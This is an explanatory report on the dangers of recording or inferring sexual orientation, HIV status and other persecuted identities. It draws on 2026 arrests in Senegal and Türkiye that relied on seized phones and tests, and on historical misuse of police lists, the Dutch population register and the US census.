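# Privacy risks of collecting or inferring sexual orientation and other persecuted identities

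## Sexual orientation as personal data, and where exposure is punished

Sexual orientation is a person's lasting pattern of attraction to people of another gender, the same gender or more than one gender. Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender, which may differ from the one recorded at birth. Clinics, employers, census offices, dating apps and advertisers hold data about both, some provided by the people themselves and some inferred. Depending on the country, exposure of this data can lead to arrest, violence or the loss of a job. Members of other persecuted minorities face similar risks from records of their faith, origin or health.

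Data on sexual orientation can also be used to detect unequal treatment. A hospital that wants to find out whether its gay patients wait longer for treatment than its other patients needs a file of names and sexual orientations. A police officer or a hostile relative would also want that file. Without it, a disparity between the groups can persist for years without anyone being able to show it.

*Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) describes the same problem in algorithmic fairness, the field that tests whether software treats groups of people equally. Most of the field's methods assume that the data records which group each person belongs to. It often does for race and legal gender. Sexual orientation and gender identity are "unobserved characteristics", meaning they are missing from the data, unknown to whoever holds it, or impossible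 to measure in any fixed way. Standard tests therefore cannot detect unfairness to queer people, that is, people whose sexual orientation, gender identity or sex characteristics differ from the norm.

### Collected data, inferred data and outing

A man visiting a sexual health clinic might tick "gay" under sexual orientation on a form so that he gets the right tests. His answer is collected data, meaning information about an identity that a person gave or an institution recorded. The clinic may keep it for decades.

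A man's phone might hold the numbers of a clinic, a few men he has dated and a gay choir. No entry states his orientation, but an advertising company could use the entries as proxies, which are recorded features that stand in for an identity nobody recorded. If the company's software labels him "probably gay", that label is inferred data, a guess about an identity drawn from other information. It is inferred data even if it is wrong. For example, a heterosexual accountant who keeps the choir's books could get the same label.

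Outing means revealing someone's sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent, whether or not the disclosure is intentional. The clinic outs its patient if it posts a letter with the clinic's name on the envelope to the house he shares with his parents. The advertising company outs him if the adverts it picks for him appear on a screen his brother also uses. Tomasev and colleagues list distress, the denial of work or schooling, ill-treatment, torture, sexual assault and killing as possible consequences. They also point to organised outing campaigns that ruined lives and drove some people to suicide.

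Collected and inferred data carry different risks. When the clinic asks about his orientation, the patient can refuse to answer or lie. He cannot do either when the advertising company infers it, and he may never learn that the label exists. However, his own answer on a signed form is far stronger evidence against him than an inferred score. Even if a clinic stops asking about orientation, its files still hold the tests it ordered and perhaps a partner's name, and both can serve as proxies.

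### The legal map in 2026

ILGA World, a federation of more than 2,300 organisations, keeps a database of laws that affect lesbian, gay, bisexual, trans and intersex people. Its June 2026 update, *Pride Month*, lists 65 UN member states that criminalise consensual same-sex acts. The total rose in 2025 for the first time in almost a decade, when Burkina Faso passed its first such law and a court in Trinidad and Tobago reversed an earlier ruling that had legalised same-sex acts.

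Two countries have changed their laws on homosexuality since ILGA World drew its maps in May 2026. Niger's military government criminalised it in a new penal code on 11 June. On 10 November the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from several former British colonies, struck down Trinidad and Tobago's ban. The journalist Colin Stewart's separate tally of countries where homosexuality is illegal rose to 66 after Niger's change and returned to 65 in mid-November (Stewart, 2026, *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90*).

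These totals depend a little on what one counts. In *LGBTQ rights update*, Salerno found no net change in 2025, because Saint Lucia and Niue had dropped their laws while Burkina Faso and Trinidad and Tobago gained them. Niue is not a UN member, so ILGA World's count of member states rose, with two additions and one removal. The longer trend is less sensitive to such choices. Stewart puts the number at more than 90 at the start of the 2000s, ILGA World (2020) counted 69 member states in December 2020, and ILGA World (2023) counted 64 in March 2023.

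Seven UN member states prescribe the death penalty for same-sex acts, and in five more the law is unclear, according to GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time*, an Irish report on the 2026 data. In 2023 ILGA World named six: Brunei, Iran, Mauritania, Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Nigeria, where the penalty applies in twelve northern states. The seventh is probably Uganda, whose Anti-Homosexuality Act came into force two months after ILGA World published its list.

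The content of these laws matters as much as their number. An older type of law punishes a sexual act, so a prosecutor has to prove that the act took place, and a clinic form on which someone ticked "gay" is at most indirect evidence of it. Some newer laws and bills reach further. Niger's code, as quoted in Associated Press' *Niger military junta introduces new penal code criminalizing homosexuality* (2026), sets five to ten years in prison for anyone who "practices" what it calls LGBTQIA+ acts. The same penalty applies to those who officiate at, witness or organise a same-sex marriage, so a guest list can endanger people who are not gay. Ghana's parliament passed a bill in May 2026 that would imprison people for up to three years if they "identify" as LGBTQ, as Stewart's *Homosexuality is now illegal in 66 nations* (2026) describes it. Under a law like that, the clinic form would be close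 to a confession. The bill was not yet law in early November, when De Barros's *Ghana’s Anti-LGBTQ+ Bill* (2026) reported that parliament was still correcting errors before sending it to the president.

Other laws restrict speech and association, often as bans on "promotion" or "propaganda". GCN reports that at least 63 countries limit expression on LGBTI issues and at least 61 put legal barriers in the way of organisations that work on them openly. Kazakhstan and Belarus recently adopted laws of this kind. Russia has gone further by declaring the LGBTI movement an "extremist organisation", and its authorities have raided clubs and charged people with extremism. In such places, a membership list, a donation record or a newsletter subscription may be dangerous even if it reveals nothing about anyone's sex life.

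Proposals also come and go quickly. In mid-June, Human Rights Watch's *Abusive Anti-LGBT Proposals Resurface in Türkiye* (2026) warned of plans to jail LGBT people in the country. Two days later, the provisions were gone from the draft, according to bianet's *Anti-LGBTI+ amendments removed from draft judicial package* (2026).

A map of statutes shows what states may legally do to people, but it is weak evidence of what they actually do. ILGA World's 2023 total included two states that had no explicit ban but used other laws to prosecute. Mali criminalised homosexuality in December 2024, but the first convictions came almost two years later, in October 2026, when a court sentenced two men to a year in prison for "unnatural" acts (Manoël-Florisse 2026, *Mali*). Senegal tightened its law in March 2026, and a wave of arrests followed immediately.

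### Who can do harm besides the state

Security engineers use "adversary" to mean anyone who might use data against the person it describes. The police are one of several adversaries, but unlike most others, they normally need evidence for a court, and they can seize a phone or order a company to hand over its files.

Relatives don't have an official's powers but seldom need them, because they live in the same house, open the post, know the phone's passcode and share the streaming account. For a teenager who depends on their parents, being found out at home may be worse than anything a distant official could do. An employer or landlord can turn a person away on a hint alone, without giving the reason, which makes the harm hard to prove.

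Blackmailers, by contrast, gain from keeping the secret. Criminal law helps them because a victim who reports the threat to the police has to explain it, and in 65 countries that may mean admitting a crime. Repealing the law makes blackmail harder, but a man may still fear how his family or employer would react.

Crowds and lone attackers need a name and a place to find someone, but they can act on suspicion alone, without a trial. Manoël-Florisse writes that two men suspected of being gay were murdered in Bamako, Mali's capital, on 14 and 18 October 2026, about a week before the court passed its first sentences under the new law.

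Protection against one adversary may do nothing against another. Encrypting messages in transit stops an eavesdropper on the network, but not a brother who picks up the unlocked phone. A rule that the police must get a warrant does not bind a landlord. Keeping the data in a country with strong courts may defeat a foreign prosecutor, but it does not stop people at home from seeing a revealing envelope on the doormat. A country's absence from ILGA World's map does not mean that disclosure is safe there, because the map records only what states do.

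### A wrong guess can harm as much as a right one

Software that guesses sexual orientation badly is often no less dangerous to the people it labels than software that guesses well. If it wrongly labels a heterosexual man as gay, someone who believes the label and would beat or fire a gay man will do the same to him, even though he has not been outed.

Ghana's bill would criminalise "real or imputed" identities, according to the International Commission of Jurists in *Ghana* (2026), which could include people wrongly identified as gay. A person under suspicion also has no good way to clear their name, because no document proves heterosexuality and a marriage proves little. A mistaken accusation can also expose other people if the police search the accused man's phone and find gay friends there.

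Poor accuracy gives some protection against an adversary who has to prove a case and cares about error. A judge who weighs evidence honestly should give little weight to an unreliable guess, and if everyone knows that a label is often wrong, the people it fits can deny it more easily. Poor accuracy gives almost no protection against an angry neighbour, or against a manager with forty applicants for one job, who loses nothing by rejecting the wrong one. It also puts mislabelled people at risk without sparing those whom the software labels correctly.

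### Records that outlast the law

In Trinidad and Tobago, a colonial-era statute from 1925 punished "buggery" with five years in prison and "gross indecency" between men with two. A 1986 act replaced these provisions. One section banned sexual acts short of intercourse except those done in private by a consenting man and woman over 16, so the ban applied to same-sex couples. Jason Jones, an activist born in Trinidad, challenged the law and won in the High Court in 2018. Human Dignity Trust's *Jason Jones v Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago* records that the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in March 2025. Jones then won again in London.

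Much of the dispute was technical. The 1976 constitution has a clause that shields older laws from challenge, and the first issue listed in the court's summary, JCPC's *The Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago and others v Jason Jones* (2026), was whether the 1986 sections had merely re-enacted the old ones and so were protected by the clause. A man who told his employer in 2019 that he was gay would have done so while the High Court's ruling stood. Six years later, a three-judge court read the same clause differently. From then until November 2026, the same note in his personnel file would have pointed to an offence that carried a prison term.

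The final ruling cannot be appealed, so Trinidadians are in a better position than before. But the case shows that the law on the day data is collected is a poor guide to later risk. Burkina Faso and Niger show this more clearly, because they had no earlier ban to revive. A health project that recorded its patients' sexual orientation in Niamey in 2020 broke no rule and put no one at risk of prosecution. Its files, if they survive, now list people whom the state can jail for five to ten years.

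The number of criminalising countries has fallen from more than 90 a generation ago to 65 today, but that overall trend is little help to someone deciding what to store in a particular country. Mali, Trinidad and Tobago, Burkina Faso and Niger all went against it within about eighteen months. Forecasts are unreliable too. At the start of 2026 Salerno, who follows these laws for a living, correctly expected Niger to criminalise but thought a Privy Council ruling unlikely before 2027. Wrongly deleting a field is also easier to fix than wrongly keeping it, because a clinic can ask its patients again but can't take back a copy somebody has made.

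Laws change, and people move between countries. A record of a man's sexual orientation made in Paris or Toronto can put him at risk if he flies home to Dakar for a funeral or is sent back after his asylum claim fails.

### Other identities that data can reveal

Tomasev and colleagues expect that what researchers learn from queer communities will carry over to religion, race, disability and class. The same reasoning applies at least to religion, ethnicity, migration status, HIV status and transgender history, which are often invisible until data reveals them. A convert can look and dress like the neighbours, and a person whose visa has just expired looks no different from before. A person with HIV on effective treatment may show no sign of it, and a transgender woman's colleagues may not know she is transgender until an old certificate turns up with another name on it.

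These identities become data in different ways, which affects what one can do about the risks. No test can establish sexual orientation the way a blood test establishes HIV status. Migration status exists only because a state records it, so the most likely persecutor already has the data. Ethnicity is sometimes visible and sometimes indicated by a surname, a birthplace or an entry on an identity card. A state may itself force transgender people to disclose their identity. ILGA World notes a US Supreme Court decision under which new passports must show the sex assigned at birth, so showing the passport at a border outs a holder whose appearance does not match.

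People can also infer one identity from another. Many take an HIV diagnosis as a sign that a man is gay, often wrongly. A clinic that secures its records of sexual orientation but is careless with HIV test results therefore gives patients little protection.

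## Arrests that followed from phones, chats and health tests

In 2026 police in Senegal and Türkiye carried out mass arrests of people they took to be gay or transgender, and in both countries the suspects' phones were used as evidence. Senegal punishes same-sex acts with prison, but Türkiye does not, so prosecutors there brought other charges, mainly obscenity, prostitution and breaches of the law on associations. How personal data leads to an arrest is better documented in Senegal, because police there issue statements after many arrests and often explain how they found the suspects.

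### Senegal's new law and the arrests around it

Senegal has punished same-sex acts since 1965. On 11 March 2026 its parliament amended article 319 of the penal code, raising the maximum sentence from five years to ten. The amendment also made it an offence to promote or "glorify" homosexuality, or to support or finance LGBT people and organisations. The president signed it on 27 March. The new offences may matter more than the longer sentence to someone deciding what to keep on a phone, because a record of paying an LGBT association, or of offering a room to a friend in hiding, could now itself be evidence of an offence.

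The arrests started before the vote. Human Rights Watch reports in *Senegal* (2026) that at least five men were detained in the Thiès region in December 2025 and twelve in Dakar in February 2026, on charges that included "acts against nature" and intentional transmission of HIV. Police and gendarmes then made arrests in Rosso, Saint-Louis, Yeumbeul, Ziguinchor and other places. Both the president and his former prime minister had promised a tougher law during the 2024 election campaign. The amendment therefore looks more like one step in a crackdown than its cause, although people Human Rights Watch interviewed said it set off new attacks.

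Nobody has a firm total. The African Forum for the Defence of Human Rights (RADDHO), a Senegalese organisation, counted at least 212 arrests between February and July. For the same months, Human Rights Watch also cites a count of more than 300 by the HIV Justice Network, which campaigns against prosecuting people for having HIV, but says it could not verify that total. The network's running chronology, *Senegal*, had reached 308 by the end of August. It relies heavily on Senegalese news sites, which often reprint police statements. It probably misses arrests that no journalist reported, so the real number is probably higher than either count.

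The arrests continued after the summer. Stewart's *Senegal adds 35 arrests to its ongoing anti-gay repression* (2026) appeared in mid-October. At the end of that month, a prosecutor in the northern region of Louga announced that 32 people would stand trial, according to Leadership's *Senegal Charges 32 Over Homosexuality, HIV Transmission* (2026). Some of them may be among the 35. The charges in Louga include "unlawful collection of personal data", a type of offence that normally exists to protect people's privacy.

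### From one arrest to the next

Human Rights Watch cites a statement by Senegalese security officials that their arrests resulted from information from phones they had seized earlier, allegations by third parties, and raids on private premises. The statement has some credibility because it comes from the side that made the arrests.

The HIV Justice Network's chronology includes a case from Yeumbeul, on the edge of Dakar, based on a police account reported by a local news site. A man complained that someone had obtained his phone number by posing as a customer and had then made sexual advances to him. Shortly after midnight on 29 August, officers brought in the person he accused. According to the police, the suspect admitted the advances and said that he was homosexual. Under questioning in custody, he gave them information about several people whom the police describe as his partners, and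 officers arrested three of them. A health centre tested the suspects' blood and found HIV in two. The police also searched the seized phones and reported that WhatsApp and Messenger messages revealed a "network" of communication about homosexual activity. On that basis they held all four and sent them to the prosecutor.

In this version, the three further names came out of the interrogation, and the messages served to justify keeping everyone in custody. The real order may have been different. Officers who have a man's phone can confront him with names from his chats, and a statement that credits his answers leaves out both that and any pressure on him to answer. Either way, the three men were exposed by what someone else knew or had stored about them, so they could have been arrested even if they had wiped their own phones.

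A phone played a more direct part in a case in Kaolack, a city in central Senegal, on the night of 30 August. Firefighters posted at a beach had told the police that about a dozen men came there after dark. Officers watched the beach and caught three men as the group tried to run. All three denied the accusation at first, but the police then opened one man's phone and found intimate messages and sexual content that the three had exchanged. According to the police, the men confessed. Watching the beach apparently had not given the police enough evidence on its own.

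Other chains of arrests lasted longer. According to Manoël-Florisse's *Who is behind the arrest of 100s of LGBTQ people in Senegal?* (2026), six arrests in Linguère on 12 June were part of an investigation that began with one man's arrest on 15 May. In those four weeks, police could have searched a phone carefully or got names from informers. In the largest known case, 99 defendants went before one investigating judge near Dakar. In Saint-Louis, 47 people face trial together for homosexuality, criminal conspiracy and wilful transmission of HIV.

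Phone data is relevant to the conspiracy charge because a conspiracy consists of contact between people, which phones record. A list of group members or a call log can help show that people knew one another, even though it doesn't prove that they had sex.

Suspects in custody struggle to find lawyers. A lawyer in Dakar told Human Rights Watch that colleagues and relatives had urged him not to take such cases, because people in Senegal identify lawyers with the cause they represent. The new offence of "support" has made lawyers more afraid of being associated with these cases. As a result, few people can ask a court how the police obtained a message or whether its alleged author wrote it.

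### HIV tests and names in the newspapers

At least 84 of the 308 people in the HIV Justice Network's count also faced a charge of "voluntary HIV transmission", which the network says was based only on their HIV status. Interviewees told Human Rights Watch that since February the authorities had tested detainees without their informed consent and used positive results to add charges or prolong detention.

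The police ordered these tests after the arrest, and a health centre carried them out, so even a clinic with perfect security could not have protected the people concerned. Older records could still matter. To prove that someone transmitted HIV deliberately, a prosecutor ought to show that the person knew they had it, and an earlier test result or prescription would be the obvious proof. Of the 35 people arrested in the cases that Stewart reported in October, 13 had HIV, and only three of those were receiving treatment. If the other ten had never been diagnosed, charging them with deliberate transmission makes little sense. If they had been diagnosed but had stopped going to the clinic, fear may have been the reason, since Human Rights Watch found that people in Senegal were avoiding HIV tests and treatment because they were afraid of arrest and stigma.

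The police also acknowledged, in a statement on 13 August, that women suspects had undergone anal examinations. Manoël-Florisse's *Senegal* (2026) reports the statement and questions whether the women consented freely. In 2017 the World Medical Association called on doctors to stop taking part in forced anal examinations, saying they have no scientific value as evidence of same-sex acts. Unlike an HIV test, the examination does not measure what it is supposed to measure, yet its finding goes into a file with a doctor's authority behind it.

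Newspapers published suspects' names and HIV status before any trial, which is outing in the strict sense. The HIV Justice Network removes identifying details from its own chronology, but it cannot remove them from the articles it draws on, and a judge who dismisses a charge cannot undo their publication.

On 7 August 2026 the investigating judge in the case of the 99 defendants dismissed the charges of deliberate HIV transmission and endangering the lives of others. Charges of "acts against nature" remained against 71 defendants, and the messages and statements in the file still count as evidence against them. The other 28 went free, and the prosecutor's appeal did not suspend their release. The ruling is the clearest judicial check so far on the use of HIV tests, but prosecutors have since brought other groups before the courts on the same combination of charges, including wilful transmission.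 One of these groups is the 32 people in Louga.

Erasing 76 Crimes (2026), the news site that Stewart edits, followed up on the 28 in November. A pseudonymous observer of Senegalese public debate told the site that some of them had returned to ordinary life. His two examples were a sports journalist and a doctor, both prominent men. The doctor had tried to kill himself when the police arrested him, and a religious campaigner had used the case to suggest that the national blood supply was at risk. These stories are encouraging, but they concern men with professions and colleagues and come from someone who followed them largely through social media, so they are poor evidence about a market trader or a student whose name appeared in the same papers.

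### Türkiye's "My Family Is Safe" operations

The Turkish operations began on 12 September 2026, when a court blocked websites and social media accounts, and continued with overnight raids on homes, association offices and bars. The justice minister spoke of proceedings against 162 suspects, nine associations and 13 businesses in 15 provinces, according to Stewart's *Turkey* (2026). Authorities said they wanted to protect children and the family, and to keep society from coming to see LGBTQ+ activity as normal. By 17 September, police had taken at least 116 people into custody and courts had sent 82 of them to pretrial detention, according to Bianet's *Explained* (2026). Civicus Monitor's *Turkey launches mass crackdown on LGBTQI+ community* gives almost the same figures, 117 and 83, and adds that most of those in pretrial detention were trans women, whom prosecutors accused of prostitution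 and drug offences as well as obscenity.

A court in İzmir jailed sixteen people on 14 September. Bianet's *Private messages of detained LGBTI+s cited as obscenity evidence* (2026) reports their lawyer, Ahmet Rodi Polat, as saying that police obtained their phone passwords without a court order, searched the phones, and put messages and photos into the case file as evidence of obscenity. Polat is not a neutral witness, since he represents the defendants and co-chairs the local branch of the Human Rights Association. However, he is well placed to know what the file contains, and a false claim about it would be easy to expose. Whether the officers had an order is a question for a judge. Elsewhere in the operation, "obscenity" meant material that children might see. If Polat is right, the İzmir file extends the term to private messages and photos.

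Police also seized digital devices in bulk. The Istanbul prosecutor's office listed them among the items from its raids, along with drugs, smuggled alcohol and a firearm, and Civicus Monitor reports that officers took the devices of activists whose homes they searched. Bianet's *Turkey's anti-LGBTI+ crackdown* (2026) reports that on 26 October more than 80 people were still in pretrial detention and prosecutors had produced an indictment in only one of the investigations. A lawyer for one of the associations argued that the authorities had selected people first and searched for evidence afterwards.

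More indictments came in November. The largest known one names 17 people connected with Kaos GL, Türkiye's oldest queer rights organisation. The cybercrime bureau of the Ankara prosecutor's office based it on news items, reviews of television series and works of art, according to Bianet's *Kaos GL iddianamesi* (2026). A journalist is accused of running the organisation's Instagram account. The prosecutors wrote in the indictment that the report on the digital evidence was not ready, according to Kısa Dalga's *İddianame yazıldı* (2026). The seized devices had therefore contributed nothing to the charge when it was filed. Three of the accused were released after the indictment, while the journalist and four board members stayed in prison. The first hearing is on 24 December.

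In Istanbul, prosecutors filed six indictments against 21 founders, members and managers of associations, eight of whom were in detention. They sought prison sentences of one to three years and the dissolution of six associations (Haberler, *Ailem Güvende iddianamelerinde 21 şüpheliye hapis, 6 derneğe fesih istendi*, 2026). Against one of these associations, SPoD, they cited its activities, its social media posts and the grants it had received (Bianet, *SPoD hakkında kapatma talebi*, 2026). In cases against trans women, investigators relied on photographs from social media and allegations that the women had provided premises for prostitution (Bianet, *12 Eylül’den bugüne LGBTİ+’lara yönelik operasyonlarda neler yaşandı?*, 2026).

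The evidence that police use a phone to find its owner's friends is therefore weaker in Türkiye than in Senegal. The known indictments against activists are based on organisations' public activities. In İzmir, private messages appear as evidence against people the police had already detained. It is not yet known what the police will find on the seized devices, which presumably contain the names of far more people than the 162 suspects.

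The government denies targeting LGBT people. Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote to the ministers of justice and the interior that the charges seemed to target the associations' ordinary activities, public work and funding. Ziegler's *Türkiye* (2026) reprints the commissioner's notice of 24 November. The government replied that it had not acted "with the intention of targeting specific associations or specific individuals" and that the investigation concerned public order and the rights of victims. Sugg's *Turkey denies targeting LGBTQ+ groups over 'My Family is Safe' operation* (2026) quotes the reply and reports that the government says the cases concern alleged criminal offences. That is hard to reconcile with an indictment based on television reviews, or with what the authorities said in September about not letting such activity seem normal.

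OII Europe's *Joint letter on the recent attacks in Türkiye on LGBTI+* (2026) reports that police sealed Lambdaistanbul's office on 11 November and that the interior ministry announced new audits of eight LGBTI+ organisations on 24 November. An audit could also let officials see an association's books, which may name members, donors and staff, without seizing a device. The letter reports more than 100 people in pretrial detention, well above the other counts. It may have merged two figures, since O'Flaherty wrote that police had detained more than 100 people and that courts had remanded most of them.

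### Entrapment in the Middle East and North Africa

Police in several countries were using phones this way years earlier. *All This Terror Because of a Photo*, a 2023 Human Rights Watch report, examined Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Tunisia. Its researchers spoke to 90 LGBT people who had experienced what the report calls digital targeting, and documented 45 arrests. In every arrest, security forces searched the person's phone, mostly by force or under threat. The researchers also recorded 20 cases in which security forces in Egypt, Iraq and Jordan entrapped people through Facebook and the dating app Grindr. An officer posed as someone looking for a date or a friend and talked the target into a meeting.

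Entrapment creates new evidence, unlike the Senegalese chains of arrests. In Yeumbeul the police read messages that already existed, but an officer using a false profile helps write the conversation he later submits to the court, and he can steer it towards whatever the prosecutor needs. This can happen even to a user who has never stored anything compromising. Some of the people interviewed in 2023 said that officers had put material on their phones after finding nothing there. Security flaws in dating apps make users easier to find, but police can entrap people without exploiting those flaws.

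In *Digital Crime Scenes* (2022), Afsaneh Rigot, a researcher who has worked with the free-expression organisation Article 19, studied how such cases were handled in court, using case files and interviews with lawyers from Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia. Prosecutors used chats, photos and the mere presence of certain apps as evidence, and combined old morality offences with newer telecommunications and cybercrime laws. The searches were mostly low-tech, with an officer scrolling through an unlocked phone, which encryption does not prevent.

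Both reports cover the years up to 2022. They show that the practice is old and crossed borders, but not how common it is in those countries now.

### Russia after the "extremist" ruling

Russia's Supreme Court designated the "international LGBT movement" as "extremist" on 30 November 2023, although no organisation of that name exists. Within days, police raided clubs in Moscow and checked the documents of people inside. The first criminal case, in spring 2024, was against the staff of a bar in Orenburg. Late that year police arrested the head of a travel agency, accusing him of organising trips for gay men, and he died in custody in December. By mid-2025 Human Rights Watch had counted about a hundred convictions, most for minor offences such as displaying a rainbow flag.

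In these cases the law is so broad that police need to do much less detective work. A prosecutor who has to prove participation in a "movement" that has no members can use almost any trace of association, such as a bar's payroll or a travel agency's bookings. A rainbow flag posted years ago may count as the display of a banned symbol if it is still online. The Russian cases show less clearly than the Senegalese ones how often police started from a seized phone.

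### Missing cases, missing rates

Interviews, police statements and press monitoring have different weaknesses. Human Rights Watch spoke to 39 people in Senegal, five of whom had been in detention. Former detainees can describe how officers treated them, but they often don't know how the police got their names. The police know, but they have reasons to present four acquaintances as a "network" and to say that information came from a phone or a voluntary confession when it came from an informer or a beating. Press reports repeat whatever the police told journalists. The agreement between Senegalese officials and their critics about seized phones is therefore stronger evidence than any single account. Human Rights Watch sent its findings to the authorities on 29 September and had received no reply when it published them two weeks later.

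These cases don't give a rate of harm. Estimating the danger of keeping a given message would require knowing how many phones contain such messages, how many of those the police opened, and how many searches led to an arrest. Of these, only the arrests are on record, and only in part, because cases leave no press report when they end with a bribe at the police station, when a family settles the matter itself, or when a man leaves the country before anyone comes for him. The 17 cases of online extortion in the 2023 report, in which private individuals threatened to expose people they had met through apps and social media, are probably a tiny part of the total, since victims have strong reasons to keep quiet.

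Senegalese officials list seized phones, allegations and raids as their sources, and the police in Yeumbeul and Kaolack describe people reading messages. None of these accounts involves software that guesses sexual orientation. This is weak evidence that police never use such software, since they need not disclose every tool they have. But they would not need it in these cases, because a man's chats usually make his orientation explicit and include his friends' names.

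Protecting the copy of a chat on the other person's phone matters as much as protecting one's own. Messages that delete themselves on both sides after a short time reduce what a search can find, as long as nobody has taken a screenshot, and an app that asks for no real name leaves less to match with an identity card. Organisations can keep fewer names and decide before a raid which records they could do without. These measures would have made the Kaolack case harder to prove, but they would have done little for the three men in Yeumbeul if, as the police say, their friend informed on them.

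## Registers and identity records later used against minorities

In Senegal, police found many of their suspects through data that those people and their friends had stored on their phones. Institutions also hold identity data that people cannot delete, such as police files, census returns, refugee registrations and population registers (lists of a country's residents and their current addresses). Officials usually compiled these records lawfully and for ordinary reasons, but other officials, sometimes decades later, used them to find people to arrest, deport or murder.

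Much of the research on this misuse is by the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson. Their paper *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001) lists ten cases in which population data contributed to a major human rights abuse, or in which statisticians tried to expand the data when misuse was very likely. Six of the ten are from the Holocaust.

### Police lists of homosexual men in Germany

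German police began compiling "pink lists" of suspected homosexual men around 1900. Paragraph 175 of the criminal code punished sex between men, but courts read it narrowly. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, a prosecutor had to prove an act resembling intercourse, which often required police to catch the men in the act. Convictions typically numbered in the hundreds each year, so a man could be on a list for a long time without being tried.

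In 1934, the year after Hitler took power, a new section of the Gestapo, the secret police, ordered police forces across Germany to send in their lists of homosexual men. The government widened Paragraph 175 in September 1935 to cover a broad range of "lewd" behaviour, and a year later Heinrich Himmler set up a central office to combat homosexuality and abortion. Grau's *The Reich Office for the Combating of Homosexuality and Abortion* describes this office as one of fifteen central registration offices that grew out of existing police records departments.

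According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, police made about 100,000 arrests under Paragraph 175 during the Nazi period. That is more than 8,000 a year on average, far above the number of earlier convictions, even if many of the arrests never led to one. It is not possible to tell from this total how many of the men were on a list from before 1933. Arrests would have risen even without those lists, because the law was broader and the police had new orders. Police had always kept the lists for use against homosexual men, but under the Nazis the state was willing to go further against them.

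The records could still cause harm after the Nazi regime ended. According to the Holocaust Memorial Day Trust's *Gay people*, the Allies left the Nazi version of Paragraph 175 in force, and many gay men continued serving their sentences.

### The Dutch register and the deportation of Jews

The Dutch population register was an administrative system with no role in policing. H. W. Methorst, who ran the national statistics office, wrote in 1938 that the new system would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify the work of town halls and help social research. The register recorded people's religion. Germany invaded in May 1940, and by early 1941 J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor as head of population registration, had adapted the system to create separate registers of Jews and Gypsies.

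The old register alone did not provide a list of Jews. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) describes how officials compiled such lists. In January 1941 the German administration ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to report to the authorities. Of the 160,820 people who did, the Nazis classed 140,001 as Jews. Clerks copied the answers onto the cards of the population register, and the national inspectorate of registers used the forms to make two special card indexes, one of them for the German agency that selected people for deportation. This took months, and the German security police did not want to wait, so they told municipalities, province by province, to hand over lists of their Jewish inhabitants. Deportations to the death camps began in mid-July 1942.

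Very few people are known to have refused to report in 1941. This may be partly because officials already had families' names and addresses in the existing register and could notice who failed to appear.

About 73 percent of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France. Seltzer and Anderson think the register played an important part in this, and the historian Johan Blom, whose work Croes summarises, counted the near-complete registration and hard-to-forge identity cards among the main causes. Other factors may also have contributed. The SS and the Nazi Party had more influence over the civilian administration in the Netherlands than over the military administrations in Belgium and France. The Netherlands had few forests to hide in and did not border a friendly country. Organised Dutch resistance came only after most of the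 victims were dead.

Croes and Peter Tammes tested some of these explanations by comparing places within the Netherlands. They matched 126,619 names on the municipal lists of 1941 and 1942 against a memorial book of the dead. Of the Jews listed, 12 percent survived in Winschoten, in the north-east, and 52 percent in Enschede, in the east. Officials had registered Jews in the same way everywhere, so registration cannot explain the gap. Croes concludes that it cannot explain the low national survival rate either.

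The second conclusion doesn't follow. A factor that was the same in every Dutch town can't explain why death rates differed between towns, but it could still have raised the rate in all of them and so help explain differences between countries. Comparing Dutch towns cannot test that, and comparing three countries that differed in so many ways can hardly test it either.

Seltzer and Anderson also note that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, which they think is best explained by refugees avoiding registration. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that hardly anyone refused to register. Croes also found no national difference in survival between Jews of German and Dutch nationality, although German Jews in Amsterdam survived at a higher rate, perhaps because some of them held posts on the Jewish Council. But his sample includes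 only people on the registration lists, so it leaves out anyone who avoided registering.

Croes's preferred explanation is the hunt for people in hiding. Police and bounty hunters in the Netherlands caught at least 12,000 hidden Jews, whereas in Belgium, where roughly as many hid, at most 8,240 were caught. The register may still have contributed, because people in hiding had more trouble moving around where identity cards were hard to forge. It very probably made the deportations quicker and more complete, but nobody has been able to say how many more people would have survived without it.

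### The 1940 US census and Japanese Americans

A 1929 law protected answers to the 1940 US census, which included race. It allowed the Census Bureau to use them only for statistics, let only the bureau's sworn staff see individual returns, and banned any use "to the detriment" of the people they described.

Anderson and Seltzer, in *Discussion* (2006), trace how US census returns lost their legal confidentiality. In 1939 the Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies proposed a law that would give them access to individual returns. The Census Bureau's director, William Lane Austin, opposed it, and the proposal failed. Austin had to retire in 1941, and his successor, J. C. Capt, began seeking a similar change within days of his appointment. In January 1942, while the 1929 law protecting the returns was still in force, Capt told an advisory committee that if the defence authorities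 wanted the names of missing Japanese Americans, he would give them "further means of checking individuals". That March, Congress passed an amendment he had pushed for, which lifted the protection.

By then the bureau had already helped the army a great deal without handing over names. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, it published the first of several reports on people of Japanese ancestry. It then supplied counts for small districts and maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, and sent a senior statistician to San Francisco to assist with the removals. Seltzer and Anderson call such detailed tables "mesodata". The tables contain no names, but a soldier who knew that eleven Japanese Americans lived on a block could find them by going door to door.

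The government eventually held some 120,000 people in camps, according to LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*. The orders covered people of Japanese ancestry on the West Coast, so the army did not need evidence about individuals. Census tables probably saved it time, but it might well have managed without them, since many families lived in well-known neighbourhoods.

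For decades the U.S. Census Bureau said it had never released names. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reported in 2007 that the researchers Anderson and Seltzer had found memos proving otherwise. In August 1943 the treasury secretary asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area, and the bureau gave them to the Secret Service within seven days, which was legal at the time. The researchers found no such request for other parts of the country and could not tell whether the Secret Service had watched anyone on the list.

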